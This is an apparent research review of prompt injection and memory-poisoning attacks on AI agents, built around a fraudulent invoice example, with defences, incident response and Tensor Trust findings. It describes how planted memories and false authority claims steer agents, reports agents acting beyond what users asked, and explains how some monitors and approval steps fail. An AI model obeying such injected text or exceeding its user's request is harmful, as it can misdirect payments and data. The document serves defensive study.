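Under the second defence, agents planted fewer attacks but never edited or deleted a planted entry in any of the five rounds. The permission to do so came with a statement that the files' contents "should be followed", which gave them little encouragement to clean up. Correcting an agent in conversation may not help either. In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) corrected three models after a stored preference had led them to choose a risky tool, but all three relapsed in every test while the entry remained.

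Commercial models have similar weaknesses. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that outside content planted false memories in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models, and that warnings in the prompt did not reliably prevent this.

### The same attacks in a second program

Xu, Wang and colleagues repeated the 36 memory attacks in another agent program, Hermes, to find out how much the results depended on Nanobot. The success rate fell from 52.8% to 27.8% for Qwen3, from 22.2% to 5.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 11.1% to 8.3% for GLM-5 and from 8.3% to 2.8% for GPT-5.4. They didn't test scheduled tasks, because Hermes handles them differently.

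Hermes has a scanner for malicious memories, but it flagged none of the 89 attack files. The researchers instead credit the models' safety training, which they think Hermes's larger set of tools brought out.

Claude resisted the attack better in Hermes than in Nanobot, almost entirely because it acted on fewer of the instructions it had stored. It stored seven in Hermes and acted on two of them, while in Nanobot it stored eight and acted on all of them. A model that almost always obeys its stored notes in one program may therefore often ignore them in another. Nanobot's system message includes an instruction to "apply saved preferences automatically as standing instructions", without asking for confirmation. This instruction may have contributed to the high triggering rates, but the researchers didn't test Nanobot without it.

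Qwen3 and GLM-5 running in Hermes also acted on their planted memories less often in later rounds. They found the output of their earlier runs and treated the job as done, although the instruction was still in the file.

### Which stored rules agents follow

*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng et al., 2026) examines what makes an agent keep a malicious rule and follow it later. In one of its 288 cases, an imported expense file contains a rule that changes the destination account in future summaries. The researchers removed the file, started a new session and had the user ask for a routine summary. They ran GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old models, in OpenClaw and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code.

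When the agent had stored a rule from outside content, it followed that rule in 59% to 76% of later sessions. In an average of 56% of later sessions, it followed the rule and also completed the user's task with no sign of irregular behaviour. A user who checked only that the expense summary was complete would not notice the wrong account.

The researchers changed one feature in each experiment. The table shows how often the agent later followed the rule, as a share of all 120 cases.

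| Feature | Agent | Less favourable to the attacker | More favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A field naming the record the rule covers | Claude Code, GPT-5 | 25% (wrong record) | 45% (right record) |
| The same field | Claude Code, Gemini | 20% (wrong record) | 35% (right record) |
| Relevance of the product the rule promotes | OpenClaw, GPT-5 | 20% (low) | 45% (high) |
| The same relevance | Claude Code, GPT-5 | 15% (low) | 35% (high) |
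| Unrelated sessions in between | Claude Code, GPT-5 | 30% (four) | 35% (none) |
| The same interval | Claude Code, Gemini | 20% (four) | 25% (none) |

The field naming a record is the clearest case of a metadata cue, because the rest of the malicious text stayed the same. A matching field worked mainly by making the agent more likely to store the rule. GPT-5 stored 72 of the 120 rules when the field matched and 48 when it didn't, then followed 75% and 62.5% of those stored rules, a smaller difference. An attacker can fill in this field as easily as any other part of a document, so a match is no evidence that the rule is genuine. Wang, Feng and colleagues did not vary the sender's rank, so we can't tell from their results whether agents would store or follow a manager's rule more often.

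*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) splits an attack across sessions into three stages: the agent stores the injected text, the text returns in a later session, and the agent acts on it. In 486 cases with five models, agents stored the text 77.4% of the time. It returned in 86.3% of those cases, and agents acted on it in 64.6% of the cases where it returned. About 42% of all attempts succeeded.

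Injected text returned in later sessions every time if the agent had stored it in files that the program always loads. Text stored in a memory that the agent has to search returned only about half the time. When it didn't return, the reason was usually that the agent never ran the search.

The attacker's aim mattered even more. Attempts to plant false facts succeeded 73.6% of the time, compared with 35.5% for attempts to change the agent's actions and 6.8% for attempts to change its preferences. Xie, Zhu and colleagues suggest that preferences are harder to change because a false preference has to displace the criteria the agent already uses, while a false fact only has to be believed. A note that a supplier has changed banks would count as a false fact. The three kinds of attack used different tasks, though, which may explain some of the gap.

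### Why studies disagree about planting

Estimates of how easily an attacker can plant text vary widely, largely because the studies ask different things of the agent.

| Study | How the text gets into storage | Share stored |
|---|---|---|
| Xu, Wang and colleagues | The agent must choose to save text from something it read | 3% to 93%, depending on model and type of storage |
| Xie, Zhu and colleagues | The agent receives the attacker's text as a request | 77% on average |
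| Wang, Feng and colleagues | The task asks the agent to adopt a convention, with one reminder if needed | 75% to 92% for outside content |

Instructions are easiest to plant when the agent doesn't have to decide what to store. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems that automatically save material from every session. The systems stored at least part of a planted instruction in 61% to 99% of runs, but the instruction affected only 8% to 21% of later tasks. In a test with longer series of tasks, the effect faded over time in four of the five systems.

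CarryoverBench found stable rates rather than this fading, probably because Nanobot loads the whole memory file, while most of these systems search a growing store. When the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations, the instruction affected at most 5.3% of later tasks. But an agent that acts on a stored instruction can also create new copies of it, because the system saves that session too.

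The attacker's skill also matters. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored few of the memory instructions in CarryoverBench, but *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports complete success in 87.5% and 71.4% of cases, respectively, against agents running the same two models. Those attacks used emails written by a model trained for the task. The rates are somewhat inflated because the researchers had kept only cases in which inserting the false memory directly changed an agent's behaviour.

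Some agents summarise a session before storing it, which can filter out planted text. In *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), attacks succeeded about 77% of the time when agents kept the raw history and 3% to 15% when they kept only condensed lessons. Xu, Zhu and colleagues found a smaller benefit. Summaries cut the share of malicious preferences that reached memory from nearly 100% to between 61% and 64%, but every one that got through still made the agent choose the risky tool.

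## Which defenses stop a false claim of authority?

No defence in the published tests reliably distinguishes true claims of authority from false ones. The most dependable defences limit what an agent can do whether or not it believes a claim, though this delays some genuine requests. Defences that rely on the model's judgment, or on software that looks for signs of an attack, stop many crude injections but fewer plausible ones.

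### Teaching the model whom to obey

Developers can train a model to follow a ranking of instructions, such as OpenAI's chain of command. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe a version of this training at OpenAI. The model starts with every possible response and works down the ranking. If *B* is the set of responses still allowed and *C* is the set that the next message permits, the model keeps

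*B* ∩ *C* if any response is in both sets, and *B* otherwise.

A lower-ranked instruction therefore counts only if the model can follow it without breaking a higher-ranked one.

Each training exercise combines a simple high-ranking rule, such as never to reveal a PIN, with a lower-ranking message meant to override it. Another language model writes the override, tests it on the model in training and revises it. A short program grades the answers, so it is harder for the model to earn a reward with an answer that only sounds right. Some exercises contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing them counts as a failure.

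The training raised GPT-5 mini's average score from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests of whether it kept to the ranking. Against human testers, its score rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The model also became better at resisting fake system messages that gave the attacker authority, a strategy the researchers had kept out of training. It refused only a few more harmless requests, but its answers in ordinary chat became slightly worse, beating an older model's 66% of the time, down from 71%.

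This training helps most when outside text contradicts a principal. The invoice email may not contradict a principal, because it can supply a false account number without containing any instructions.

Adding warnings to the prompt takes less work than training the model, but the results are mixed. The safety prompt in *SEA* made GPT-5.4 refuse genuine requests more often, and the warnings in CarryoverBench had little effect on instructions that agents had already stored.

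A specific limit may work better than general advice. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, gave agents 100 email threads in which a colleague asked them to do one task the user had authorised and to send an outsider one message the user had not authorised. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user also told the agents that outside messages needed the user's approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two. A bookkeeper could tell an agent never to pay a new account without asking. But nobody lied to the agents in this test, and an impostor could claim the bookkeeper had already approved the account.

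### Marking outside text as data

Another defence, spotlighting, marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the He and colleagues who built *SEA*) compared it with other defences on *AgentDojo*. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, against the benchmark's "important message" attack, which falsely claims to come from the user. The times come from runs with a similar attack.

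| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate | Ordinary tasks completed | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 33.0% | 57.6% | 11 s |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as data | 34.8% | 56.5% | 13 s |
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after tool output | 28.3% | 62.0% | 14 s |
| Prompt Guard | Uses a trained classifier to look for injections | 19.8% | 40.2% | 10 s |
| PromptArmor | Has a language model remove injections | 0.5% | 54.4% | 21 s |
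| AttriGuard | Tests whether outside text caused an action | 0% | 67.4% | 32 s |
| CaMeL | Plans before reading outside text, then tracks the data | 0% | 38.0% | 165 s |

Spotlighting gave no protection here and almost none to Llama 3.3 70B, where the attack success rate fell only from 22.1% to 21.7%. The figures for ordinary tasks come from only 92 tasks, so differences of a few points mean little.

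Training stopped the same message much more often than marking did. Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections, followed it only 0.8% of the time. It also completed more ordinary tasks, mainly because it made fewer formatting errors when calling tools.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that SecAlign handled polite business emails worse than the original Llama did. They wrote pairs of emails that differed in one clause. In one email, the clause claimed that a policy or earlier agreement authorised the agent to act. In the other, it made a neutral request or mentioned that an automated reply would be fine. The agent should not have replied to either email, because the user had asked only for something like a summary.

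| Model | Replied, with claim of authority | Replied, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.0% | 49.8% |
| SecAlign | 88.2% | 85.1% |

The claim of authority added only three or four points, though this may understate its effect because some of the neutral emails also invited a reply. The larger problem was that both models often did more than the user had asked, SecAlign far more often. In a separate test, both models ignored every injection, but SecAlign reported only 54.6% of them as suspicious when asked to, compared with 89.8% for the original model. So a defence can do well against a familiar forgery and still leave the agent easy to mislead with an ordinary email like the one about the invoice.

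### Looking for signs of an attack

Some defences use separate software to inspect what an agent reads. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave their paired emails to two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard classifier. They measured how often each version rated a random email with a claim of authority as more suspicious than a random neutral one. Guessing would score 0.50, and the two versions scored 0.43 and 0.59.

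This failure is unsurprising, since the text of an email can't show whether the policy it cites exists. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. Recognising such an attack is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI gives the example of an email attack reported by outside researchers in 2025. The email looked like a routine follow-up about staff restructuring and claimed the assistant had full authorisation. It worked 50% of the time in testing.

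A classifier would face the same difficulty with the invoice email, which contains a plausible request and an account number, as a genuine notice would. A stricter classifier would catch more fraud but also block more real invoices. In the table above, Prompt Guard reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 57.6% to 40.2% and still let through a fifth of the attacks.

### Checking what caused an action

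AttriGuard doesn't try to decide whether a text is malicious. It tests whether an action depends on outside text telling the agent what to do:

1. The agent proposes a tool call, and AttriGuard holds it.
2. A language model rewrites the outside text to weaken its commands while keeping the facts. An order to pay an account, for example, becomes a statement that the text asks for such a payment.
3. The agent chooses its next step again, with the same earlier actions but the rewritten text.
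4. If the agent proposes the identical call, it goes ahead. If the agent no longer uses that tool, AttriGuard blocks the call. If it uses the same tool with different details, another language model judges whether the original call fits the user's request.

The third step should remove an injected order to email payroll data to a stranger. It might not prevent the fraudulent invoice payment, because the rewritten email would still contain the new account number and the agent would still need an account number to pay the supplier. He, Zhu and colleagues exclude cases in which the user explicitly lets outside content decide the crucial detail, such as a request to complete a to-do list in a file. Asking an agent to pay whatever account an invoice gives would be close to such a case.

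AttriGuard took about three times as long as an undefended agent. It completed more ordinary tasks than the undefended agent when both used Gemini, but slightly fewer when both used Llama (54.4% compared with 59.8%).

*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) raises the more basic objection that a defence may flag legitimate work if it treats outside influence as a sign of attack. Suppose a user asks an agent to send money to Alice, and the agent looks up her account number with a banking tool. The number has to influence the payment, but the user still chose Alice as the recipient.

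They first tested this objection on a related method, which scores how much support an action gets from the user's request and how much from outside text. In all 24 of their cases, moving a necessary detail from the request to a legitimate tool result made the same authorised action look more like an attack. On average, this harmless move changed the score more than switching to an unauthorised action did. When they set the threshold so that the method flagged no authorised actions, it caught only 25% of unauthorised actions with one scoring model and 38% with another.

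AttriGuard itself blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. It performed poorly because 57.5% of the unauthorised actions exactly matched the agent's second choice and went ahead without review by the judge, compared with 29.2% of the authorised ones. The judge blocked 85% of the unauthorised actions that reached it and 66% of the authorised ones.

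AttriGuard did better in a live test of 14 tasks, in which agents could continue after a block and chose their own actions instead of having them supplied, as in the earlier test. When outside text conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 24.3% of runs without AttriGuard and 2.9% with it. In 12 of the 13 runs in which AttriGuard blocked the unauthorised action, the agent then did what the user had authorised. But in all nine runs in which it blocked an authorised action, the user did not get the authorised result.

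AttriGuard can reduce harm over a whole task, but its verdict on a single action is poor evidence of whether the user authorised that action.

### Limiting what the agent can do

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, so the company caps refunds instead of relying on the worker to spot every lie. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also favours limits built into the system over limits written in a prompt.

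The simplest such limit is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. An agent that only summarises invoices needs no payment tool, and without one it can't pay a fraudster even if a fraudulent email deceives it. The bookkeeper's agent does need to make payments, so its operator has to restrict them, for example by amount or recipient.

Surapani and colleagues recommend checking two records whenever an agent calls a tool. These records show who delegated authority to whom and where the information behind the call came from. In the invoice case, the first would show that the bookkeeper authorised a payment to the supplier, and the second would show that the account number came from an email. A rule could then allow the payment only if the account number came from the company's own records.

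### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, builds such a rule into the way an agent works. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design, which extends one he had proposed in 2023. It uses two language models and a program that runs the plan. Applied to the invoice, it would work like this:

1. The first model reads the bookkeeper's request but none of the emails. It writes a short program to find the invoice, extract the amount and the account number, and make the payment.
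2. An interpreter runs the program and fetches the email.
3. The second model reads the email and returns the amount and the account number. It has no tools.
4. The interpreter tags both values with their source and with who may read them.
5. Before the payment, the interpreter checks the tags against the company's policy. The policy might allow an account from the supplier list but require the bookkeeper's approval for one that came from an email.

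This separates control, meaning which steps the agent takes, from the data used in those steps. The email can't add a step, because the first model wrote the program before seeing the email. It can still influence the data, such as by getting the second model to return the attacker's account number. Willison's original design had no defence against this, so CaMeL adds the tags and the policy check. The tag stays attached to the value as it moves through the program. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a recipient's address taken from an email is still marked as untrusted when the program uses it.

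*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof, for a small example agent, that this kind of tagging works no matter how the second model behaves. Some information can still leak if an attacker sees the details of refused requests. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the protection also holds only if the second model does not decide which steps the program takes.

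CaMeL stopped every attack in He, Zhu and colleagues' comparison, but with Gemini it completed only 38.0% of ordinary tasks, compared with 57.6% for the undefended agent, and took about 14 times as long. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), however, describes CaMeL's performance on *AgentDojo* as comparable to an undefended agent's. How much CaMeL reduces task completion and speed probably depends on the model and setup, and He, Zhu and colleagues were comparing it with their own defence.

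How practical CaMeL is also depends on the task. *Twin Agent* (2026) points out that planning in advance works poorly for long jobs such as software engineering, because the agent has to inspect results and change its approach. Paying an invoice is short and predictable, so CaMeL should suit it better.

A company would still have to write the policy and keep it up to date. If the policy trusted every account number from the finance department's mailbox, an attacker who had broken into that mailbox could get paid. If the policy required the bookkeeper to approve too many payments, the bookkeeper might start approving them without looking, a problem that Willison and CaMeL's developers both raise.

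### Refusal and prevention can produce the same score

An attack success rate of zero can mean either that the model resisted the attacks or that the system prevented the harm. Yin (2026) built an example of each in *The Same Zero*. An agent running a DeepSeek model faced 12 versions of an attack in each of 30 scenarios, and without a defence it complied 33.3% of the time.

The first system combined a warning in the prompt with a filter for suspicious words. The second allowed a risky action only if the platform had recorded the user's confirmation, and then checked details such as the recipient against fixed rules.

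| | Warning and word filter | Recorded confirmation and fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 0% | 0% |
| Attacks in which the model proposed the harmful action | 23.3% | 49.7% |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

With the first system, the model sometimes proposed the harmful action but usually left out details needed to carry it out. No attack succeeded, but that result depended on how this model responded to the warning, and a more persuasive message or a different model could change it. With the second system, attacks persuaded the model to propose the harmful action about half the time, but they still failed because the gate checked a record that neither the model nor the attacker could write to. In the invoice case, the gate would block payment to an unlisted account even if the agent treated the email as genuine.

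This guarantee covers only the actions that the rules check. When Yin adapted the systems to *AgentDojo*'s banking tasks, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against the second system, 1.9% against one based on the prompt warning and 4.3% without a defence. All three attacks that beat the second system changed the user's password, which the rule did not block because it checked recipients and a password change has none.

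Fixed rules also block legitimate actions. The second system completed 79.7% of the banking tasks, compared with 86.6% without a defence. It blocked rent to a new landlord and a refund to a friend, among other payments, because neither account was on its list. It would also have blocked payment to a supplier that had really changed banks. The approach works less well where legitimate recipients change often. In a test on travel tasks, a version with more complete rules blocked 29 calls, 28 of which were legitimate emails to the user's wife.

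The record must also be hard to forge. Yin cites a similar defence that stopped every attack when its records were intact but let 8.8% through when a tenth of the confirmations were forged.

Defences that depend on a model's judgment generally do much worse against attackers who adapt to them than in fixed tests. Limits enforced outside the model usually hold up better against these attackers for the actions they cover.

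### Approving the exact payment

Asking the user to approve a payment helps only if they can see what they are approving. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) requires that a compromised agent be unable to produce the approval itself, and that the approval apply only to the exact action that follows. European payment rules already similarly require a customer's authentication code to be tied to the amount and the payee.

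Many agents write their own approval requests, so a deceived agent might ask the bookkeeper to approve "the supplier's invoice" without mentioning that the account has changed. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that takes the amount and recipient from the actual tool call, shows them to the user and carries out only that call.

A simulated approver compared each request with the task. Misleading descriptions succeeded 54% of the time when the agent wrote the request and 3% of the time when the gateway wrote it. When 15 language models acted as approvers, the gateway's display raised the share of attacks they caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless actions that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part, so these figures don't show how carefully a busy bookkeeper would read the request.

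Repetition remained a problem. Flooding a simulated human approver with requests succeeded 45% to 60% of the time, even with the gateway.

An accurate display doesn't show the bookkeeper who owns the account either. They would see the correct amount and the new account number, and might approve the payment because they believed the email. Signed payment records have the same limit. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) examined the Agent Payments Protocol, a system for authorising purchases by agents, and found that its signatures could remain valid when a transaction no longer matched what the user wanted. This can happen when an attacker misleads the agent before anyone signs.

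### Can any rule handle a false context?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that separating instructions from data can't solve this problem. They draw on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on its context, including the sender, the recipient and the conditions under which it was authorised. They extend the theory to actions. Applied to the invoice, their argument runs as follows:

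1. Whether the agent should pay the new account depends on facts outside the email, such as whether the supplier has really changed banks.
2. The agent knows some of those facts only through claims that it can't check.
3. An attacker can make the same claims when they are false, so a genuine email and a fraudulent one can look identical to the agent.
4. An agent that sees the same thing in both cases must be equally likely to pay in both. If it pays with probability *p*, its chance of paying the attacker is *p* and its chance of refusing the real supplier is 1 − *p*.

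The two error rates add up to one, so at least one is 50% or more. An agent that ignores every claim in outside text sets *p* to zero. It never pays the attacker, but it also never pays a supplier that has really changed banks. Separating instructions from data therefore doesn't remove the trade-off, and it can make an agent ignore genuine approvals.

The fourth step is mathematically sound, so the argument depends on whether the second and third hold. The best reply is that the agent or its user can often check the claim and so tell the two cases apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this, and their theorem doesn't apply if a trusted verifier can tell the agent whether the action is appropriate. But they respond that each kind of check covers only some claims, and an attacker can keep inventing others.

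That response is persuasive for an assistant with broad freedom to act, but much less so for the invoice, where nearly everything depends on who owns one account. The theorem also doesn't account for how much harm each error does. Paying a real supplier a day late usually does far less harm than paying a thief, so the agent can hold the payment until someone has checked the account.

### Checking through another channel

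For the invoice, that check is a call to the supplier on a number already on file. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), which deals with fraud against people, recommends the same precaution and adds that two people should each verify any payment above a set amount.

Even suspicious agents can verify identity the wrong way. Kodathala and colleagues describe a case from *Agents of Chaos* in which two agents correctly distrusted an email, then tried to verify their owner's identity by asking for confirmation from the account that might have been compromised.

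Verification takes staff time, and a genuine payment has to wait if nobody answers. It is also uncertain how much verification protects agents, because *SEA* could not isolate the effect of checking.

Calling a stored number would defeat the fraudulent invoice email unless the attacker controlled that number too. The attacker might have an accomplice at the supplier, or might have changed the number in the company's records before sending the invoice. The company therefore has to protect its contact list as carefully as its payment tool, and an agent that reads outside email should not be able to edit the list.

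## What prevents a second compromise after the first?

After an agent pays a fraudster, its operator has to decide what to fix before the agent handles payments again. Criminologists faced a similar problem with burglary, and they used the first offence to predict where and when the next was likely, and often how the offender would get in. There is fairly good evidence that this approach reduces burglary. For agents, the right response depends on what the first compromise left behind, and researchers have tested only parts of that response.

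### The Kirkholt project

Kirkholt was a council estate of 2,280 homes in Rochdale, near Manchester, where burglars broke into about one home in four each year. Forrester, Chatterton and Pease (1988) report in *The Kirkholt Burglary Prevention Project, Rochdale* that the chance of a second burglary there in 1986 was over four times the chance of a first. The project team therefore gave priority to recent victims. This also kept the pace manageable, because the team could respond to each burglary as it happened instead of securing the whole estate at once.

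The team first interviewed 76 convicted burglars, 237 victims and 136 neighbours. Almost half of the burglaries involved cash from coin-operated gas and electricity meters. Burglars nearly always got in by the first route they tried, and new window locks were of little use in a home with a door that gave way to a push. The team then offered victims several measures:

- another way of paying for fuel, so that the coin meter could go
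- stronger locks and fittings at the points where burglars actually got in
- postcodes marked on valuables
- a "cocoon" neighbourhood watch, in which the six or so nearest households kept an eye on the burgled home

Burglaries fell from 316 in the first nine months of 1986 to 147 in the same months of 1987, while they rose slightly in the rest of the police sub-division. *The Kirkholt Burglary Prevention Project*, a follow-up report by Forrester, Frenz and colleagues (1990), records 526 burglaries in the year before the full programme and 132 in its third year, a fall of 75%. Burglary in the rest of the sub-division fell by 24% over roughly the same period. Neither report found signs that burglars had moved to nearby areas.

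The number of households burgled more than once fell from 41 to 8 between two seven-month periods. Most of that drop could be expected from the general fall in burglary, because repeats fall faster than burglaries overall even when every home gets the same protection. If the share of homes burgled falls from one in four to one in ten, the share burgled twice by chance falls from one in 16 to one in 100. Forrester and colleagues calculated that the general decline alone would have cut repeats to 27% of their earlier level, or about 11 households, only three more than the actual 8. According to the 1990 report, the first evaluation found no statistically persuasive fall in repeats beyond the general one. Protecting victims may still have caused much of the general fall, because their neighbours were offered better security too.

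We can't tell from the project which measure worked. Removing the coin meters probably mattered, since the share of burglaries involving stolen meter cash fell from 48% to 1%. Some tenants may have emptied their own meters and reported a burglary, but the team estimated that these cases made up at most a quarter of reported burglaries, too few to account for the whole drop.

The burglaries that remained were different. Forrester and colleagues found that the share involving audio-visual equipment rose from 33% to 43%, and the share with entry through a door rose from 36% to 54%. The share of victims who had lived in their home for a year or less rose from 21% at the start to almost 40% at the end. The total was much smaller by then, so these shares may have risen just because the project prevented the easier burglaries, without burglars changing their methods. An operator who fixes an agent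 should likewise expect the remaining attacks to differ from the one that prompted the fix.

### Later evaluations

Grove, Farrell and colleagues (2012), in *Preventing Repeat Victimization*, reviewed 31 evaluations of similar projects, 22 of them on residential burglary. To compare the projects, they calculated an odds ratio for each:

(*a* × *d*) ÷ (*b* × *c*),

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of crimes before and after in the protected group, and *c* and *d* are the same numbers in a comparison group. If crime halves in the protected group and stays constant in the other, the ratio is 2. If protection makes no difference, it is 1.

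The average across the 27 studies with usable figures was 1.18, which means about 15% fewer crimes with protection than without. The reduction was 17% for residential burglary. Crime fell relative to the comparison group in 19 of the 27 studies, but the drop was statistically significant in only four, partly because Grove and colleagues doubled the usual estimate of each study's variance as a precaution. The evidence for the average effect is therefore stronger than the evidence that any single project worked.

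The comparisons were often weak because Grove and colleagues accepted studies that compared a project with the rest of the surrounding area, which may have differed in other ways. Most studies also counted repeat victims only in the protected group, so the 15% refers to all crime, not to repeats. The College of Policing adds that the review did not examine the conditions in which such projects work best. A later randomised trial in New Zealand gave burglary victims locks and lights and found no significant reduction in repeats during its first year. But half of the installations took 19 days or more, so many homes were unprotected when the risk was highest.

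In the older projects too, crime tended to fall more where a larger share of eligible victims received the measures, according to the 12 studies with data on this. Giving victims advice reduced crime less than fitting locks did. Farrell (1995), in an earlier article also called *Preventing Repeat Victimization*, argues that quick, temporary protection may be the most efficient kind because the risk of another crime peaks soon after the first.

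An operator could switch off a compromised agent's payment tool, or require a person to approve every payment, until someone has found the cause. The risk of a repeat is high soon after a burglary. That isn't necessarily true for agents, but an attacker who has just succeeded has an obvious reason to try again.

### Matching the response to the cause

The cause of an agent's second compromise could lie in the model, the conversation, the stored files or a stolen password, and each needs a different response. Jing and colleagues point out that it is hard to contain a failure without first working out which agent, message and step caused it.

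| What could lead to another compromise | Response | Evidence from agents |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed weakness in the model, its instructions or its permissions | Repair or replace the component everywhere it runs | Newer models and outside limits stop more of the same attacks |
| The conversation so far | End the session | Harmful histories influence some models, but recovery is untested |
| Instructions or false facts in storage | Restore files and scheduled tasks from before the attack | Planted text can keep working while it remains; full restoration is apparently untested |
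| Stolen passwords or access keys | Revoke them and issue new ones | None specific to agents; this is ordinary incident response |

Restarting an agent brings back the same model with the same weakness. The operator needs to fix whatever let the attack through in every agent that shares it, because the next attack may target a different agent. A newer model can help, since it often resists attacks that worked on its predecessor. Payment limits enforced by software outside the model can protect the money even if the same pretext works on the new model. The Kirkholt team similarly removed the coin meters so that there was no meter cash to steal.

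Ending the session is easy and should remove any precedent that the first compromise set, because it discards the conversation. But stored files remain, and they can carry the attacker's instructions into the next session.

After a compromise, restoring the agent's memory, settings and scheduled tasks from a copy made before the attack is safer than just telling the agent that a stored entry is false. Models have relapsed after such corrections while the entry remained. An agent may also identify a planted instruction as an injection but still leave it in the file.

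The operator has to restore a copy made before the agent stored the text, which may have happened weeks before anyone noticed harm. This requires dated copies and a log of what changed each file. Restoring an old copy also discards genuine notes made since then, and the agent may read the attacker's email again if it is still in the mailbox. Jing and colleagues warn that rolling back is much harder when several agents share a memory.

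An attacker who has stolen a password or access key can use it without going through the agent, so starting a new session or clearing the agent's memory won't stop them. The operator has to revoke the credential and end any open logins that would survive a password change.

A sensible order for these steps is to suspend the agent and its scheduled tasks, save the logs, revoke credentials, restore the files and then repair the weakness. If the operator restores the files before revoking the stolen key, the attacker can use the key to change them again. This order follows ordinary incident response, and experiments on agents have apparently not compared it with others.

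Before restarting the agent, the operator can try the original attack on an isolated copy. One failed attempt proves little, because results vary between runs. If the attack used to succeed 30% of the time, an unrepaired agent would still resist ten attempts in a row about 3% of the time. If it used to succeed 5% of the time, an unrepaired agent would resist all ten about 60% of the time, and the operator would need about 59 failed attempts in a row to bring that chance down to about 5%.

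In the invoice case, the attacker probably stole no credentials. The agent may have saved the false account number, so the operator should check the agent's memory file and the company's supplier list for it. To fix the underlying weakness, the operator can require approval for new accounts through a rule outside the model.

### Repair and reuse in a prompt injection game

People who defend a language model often repair it after an attack succeeds, and the repairs help. The best evidence comes from Tensor Trust, an online game that prompt injection researchers released in 2023. Each player had a virtual bank account guarded by a language model, and wrote the model's instructions for when to let someone in. Other players tried to get in by sending the model text. An attack succeeded only if the model's whole reply was "access granted", and the attacker then took 5% or 10% of the balance. Players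 could see the full text of every attack on their account, the model's reply and the money lost.

*What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed all 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024. About 416,000 were attacks on other players, and 7.9% of these succeeded. The rest were tests that players ran on their own defences or in a practice area. Most defences used GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the others used Claude Instant or PaLM 2.

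The researchers grouped nearly identical texts into families, then identified 12,531 breaches in which a family beat a particular player's defence for the first time. Many players had lost interest in the game, and the defence's owner returned within a week in only 27% of cases. Of the breaches whose owner returned, 32% led to a changed defence within an hour and 78% within a week.

Attacks from the same family worked less often after the change. For 218 breaches, the family attacked the player again both before and after the change. The table compares the family's success rate against that player with its success rate against other defenders over the same periods.

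| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Against the breached player | 54% | 24% |
| Against other defenders | 30% | 28% |

The rate fell by 30 points for the breached players and by 2 for the others, a difference of 28 points. Subtracting the change among other defenders allows for the possibility that an attack stopped working on everyone, for example because players had learned to block it. Chen and colleagues' main estimate is 24.5 points, with a plausible range of about 13 to 36. It is based on 203 breaches in which the family attacked both the breached player and other defenders in both periods, and it gives more weight to breaches measured more precisely.

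Players chose whether to change their defences and attackers chose whether to return, so this evidence is weaker than an experiment's. But when players changed nothing after a breach, the success rate didn't fall, and later attacks from the same family still succeeded 55% of the time.

The repairs were also incomplete. After owners changed their defences, the exact text that had caused the breach still succeeded 36% of the time, down from 86%. The repaired defences resisted that family of attacks only about as well as other owners' defences did. The repairs seem to have fixed an unusual weakness without making the models generally secure.

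An owner may have little time to revoke a leaked access code. Some attacks made the model reveal the code that opened the account. In 68% of these cases, the attacker entered the code and took the money within an hour.

### Victims who reused the attack

The records that helped players repair their defences also gave them working attacks. Chen and colleagues checked whether a player who received a text used it against someone else within a week. For comparison, they used texts that the player never received but that other players were sending at about the same time to similar accounts guarded by the same model.

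| Text | Used against another player within a week |
|---|---|
| Received, and beat the player's defence | 10.0% |
| Received, and revealed the access code | 7.4% |
| Received, and nearly succeeded | 1.0% |
| Received, and failed | 0.7% |
| Never received | 0.03% |

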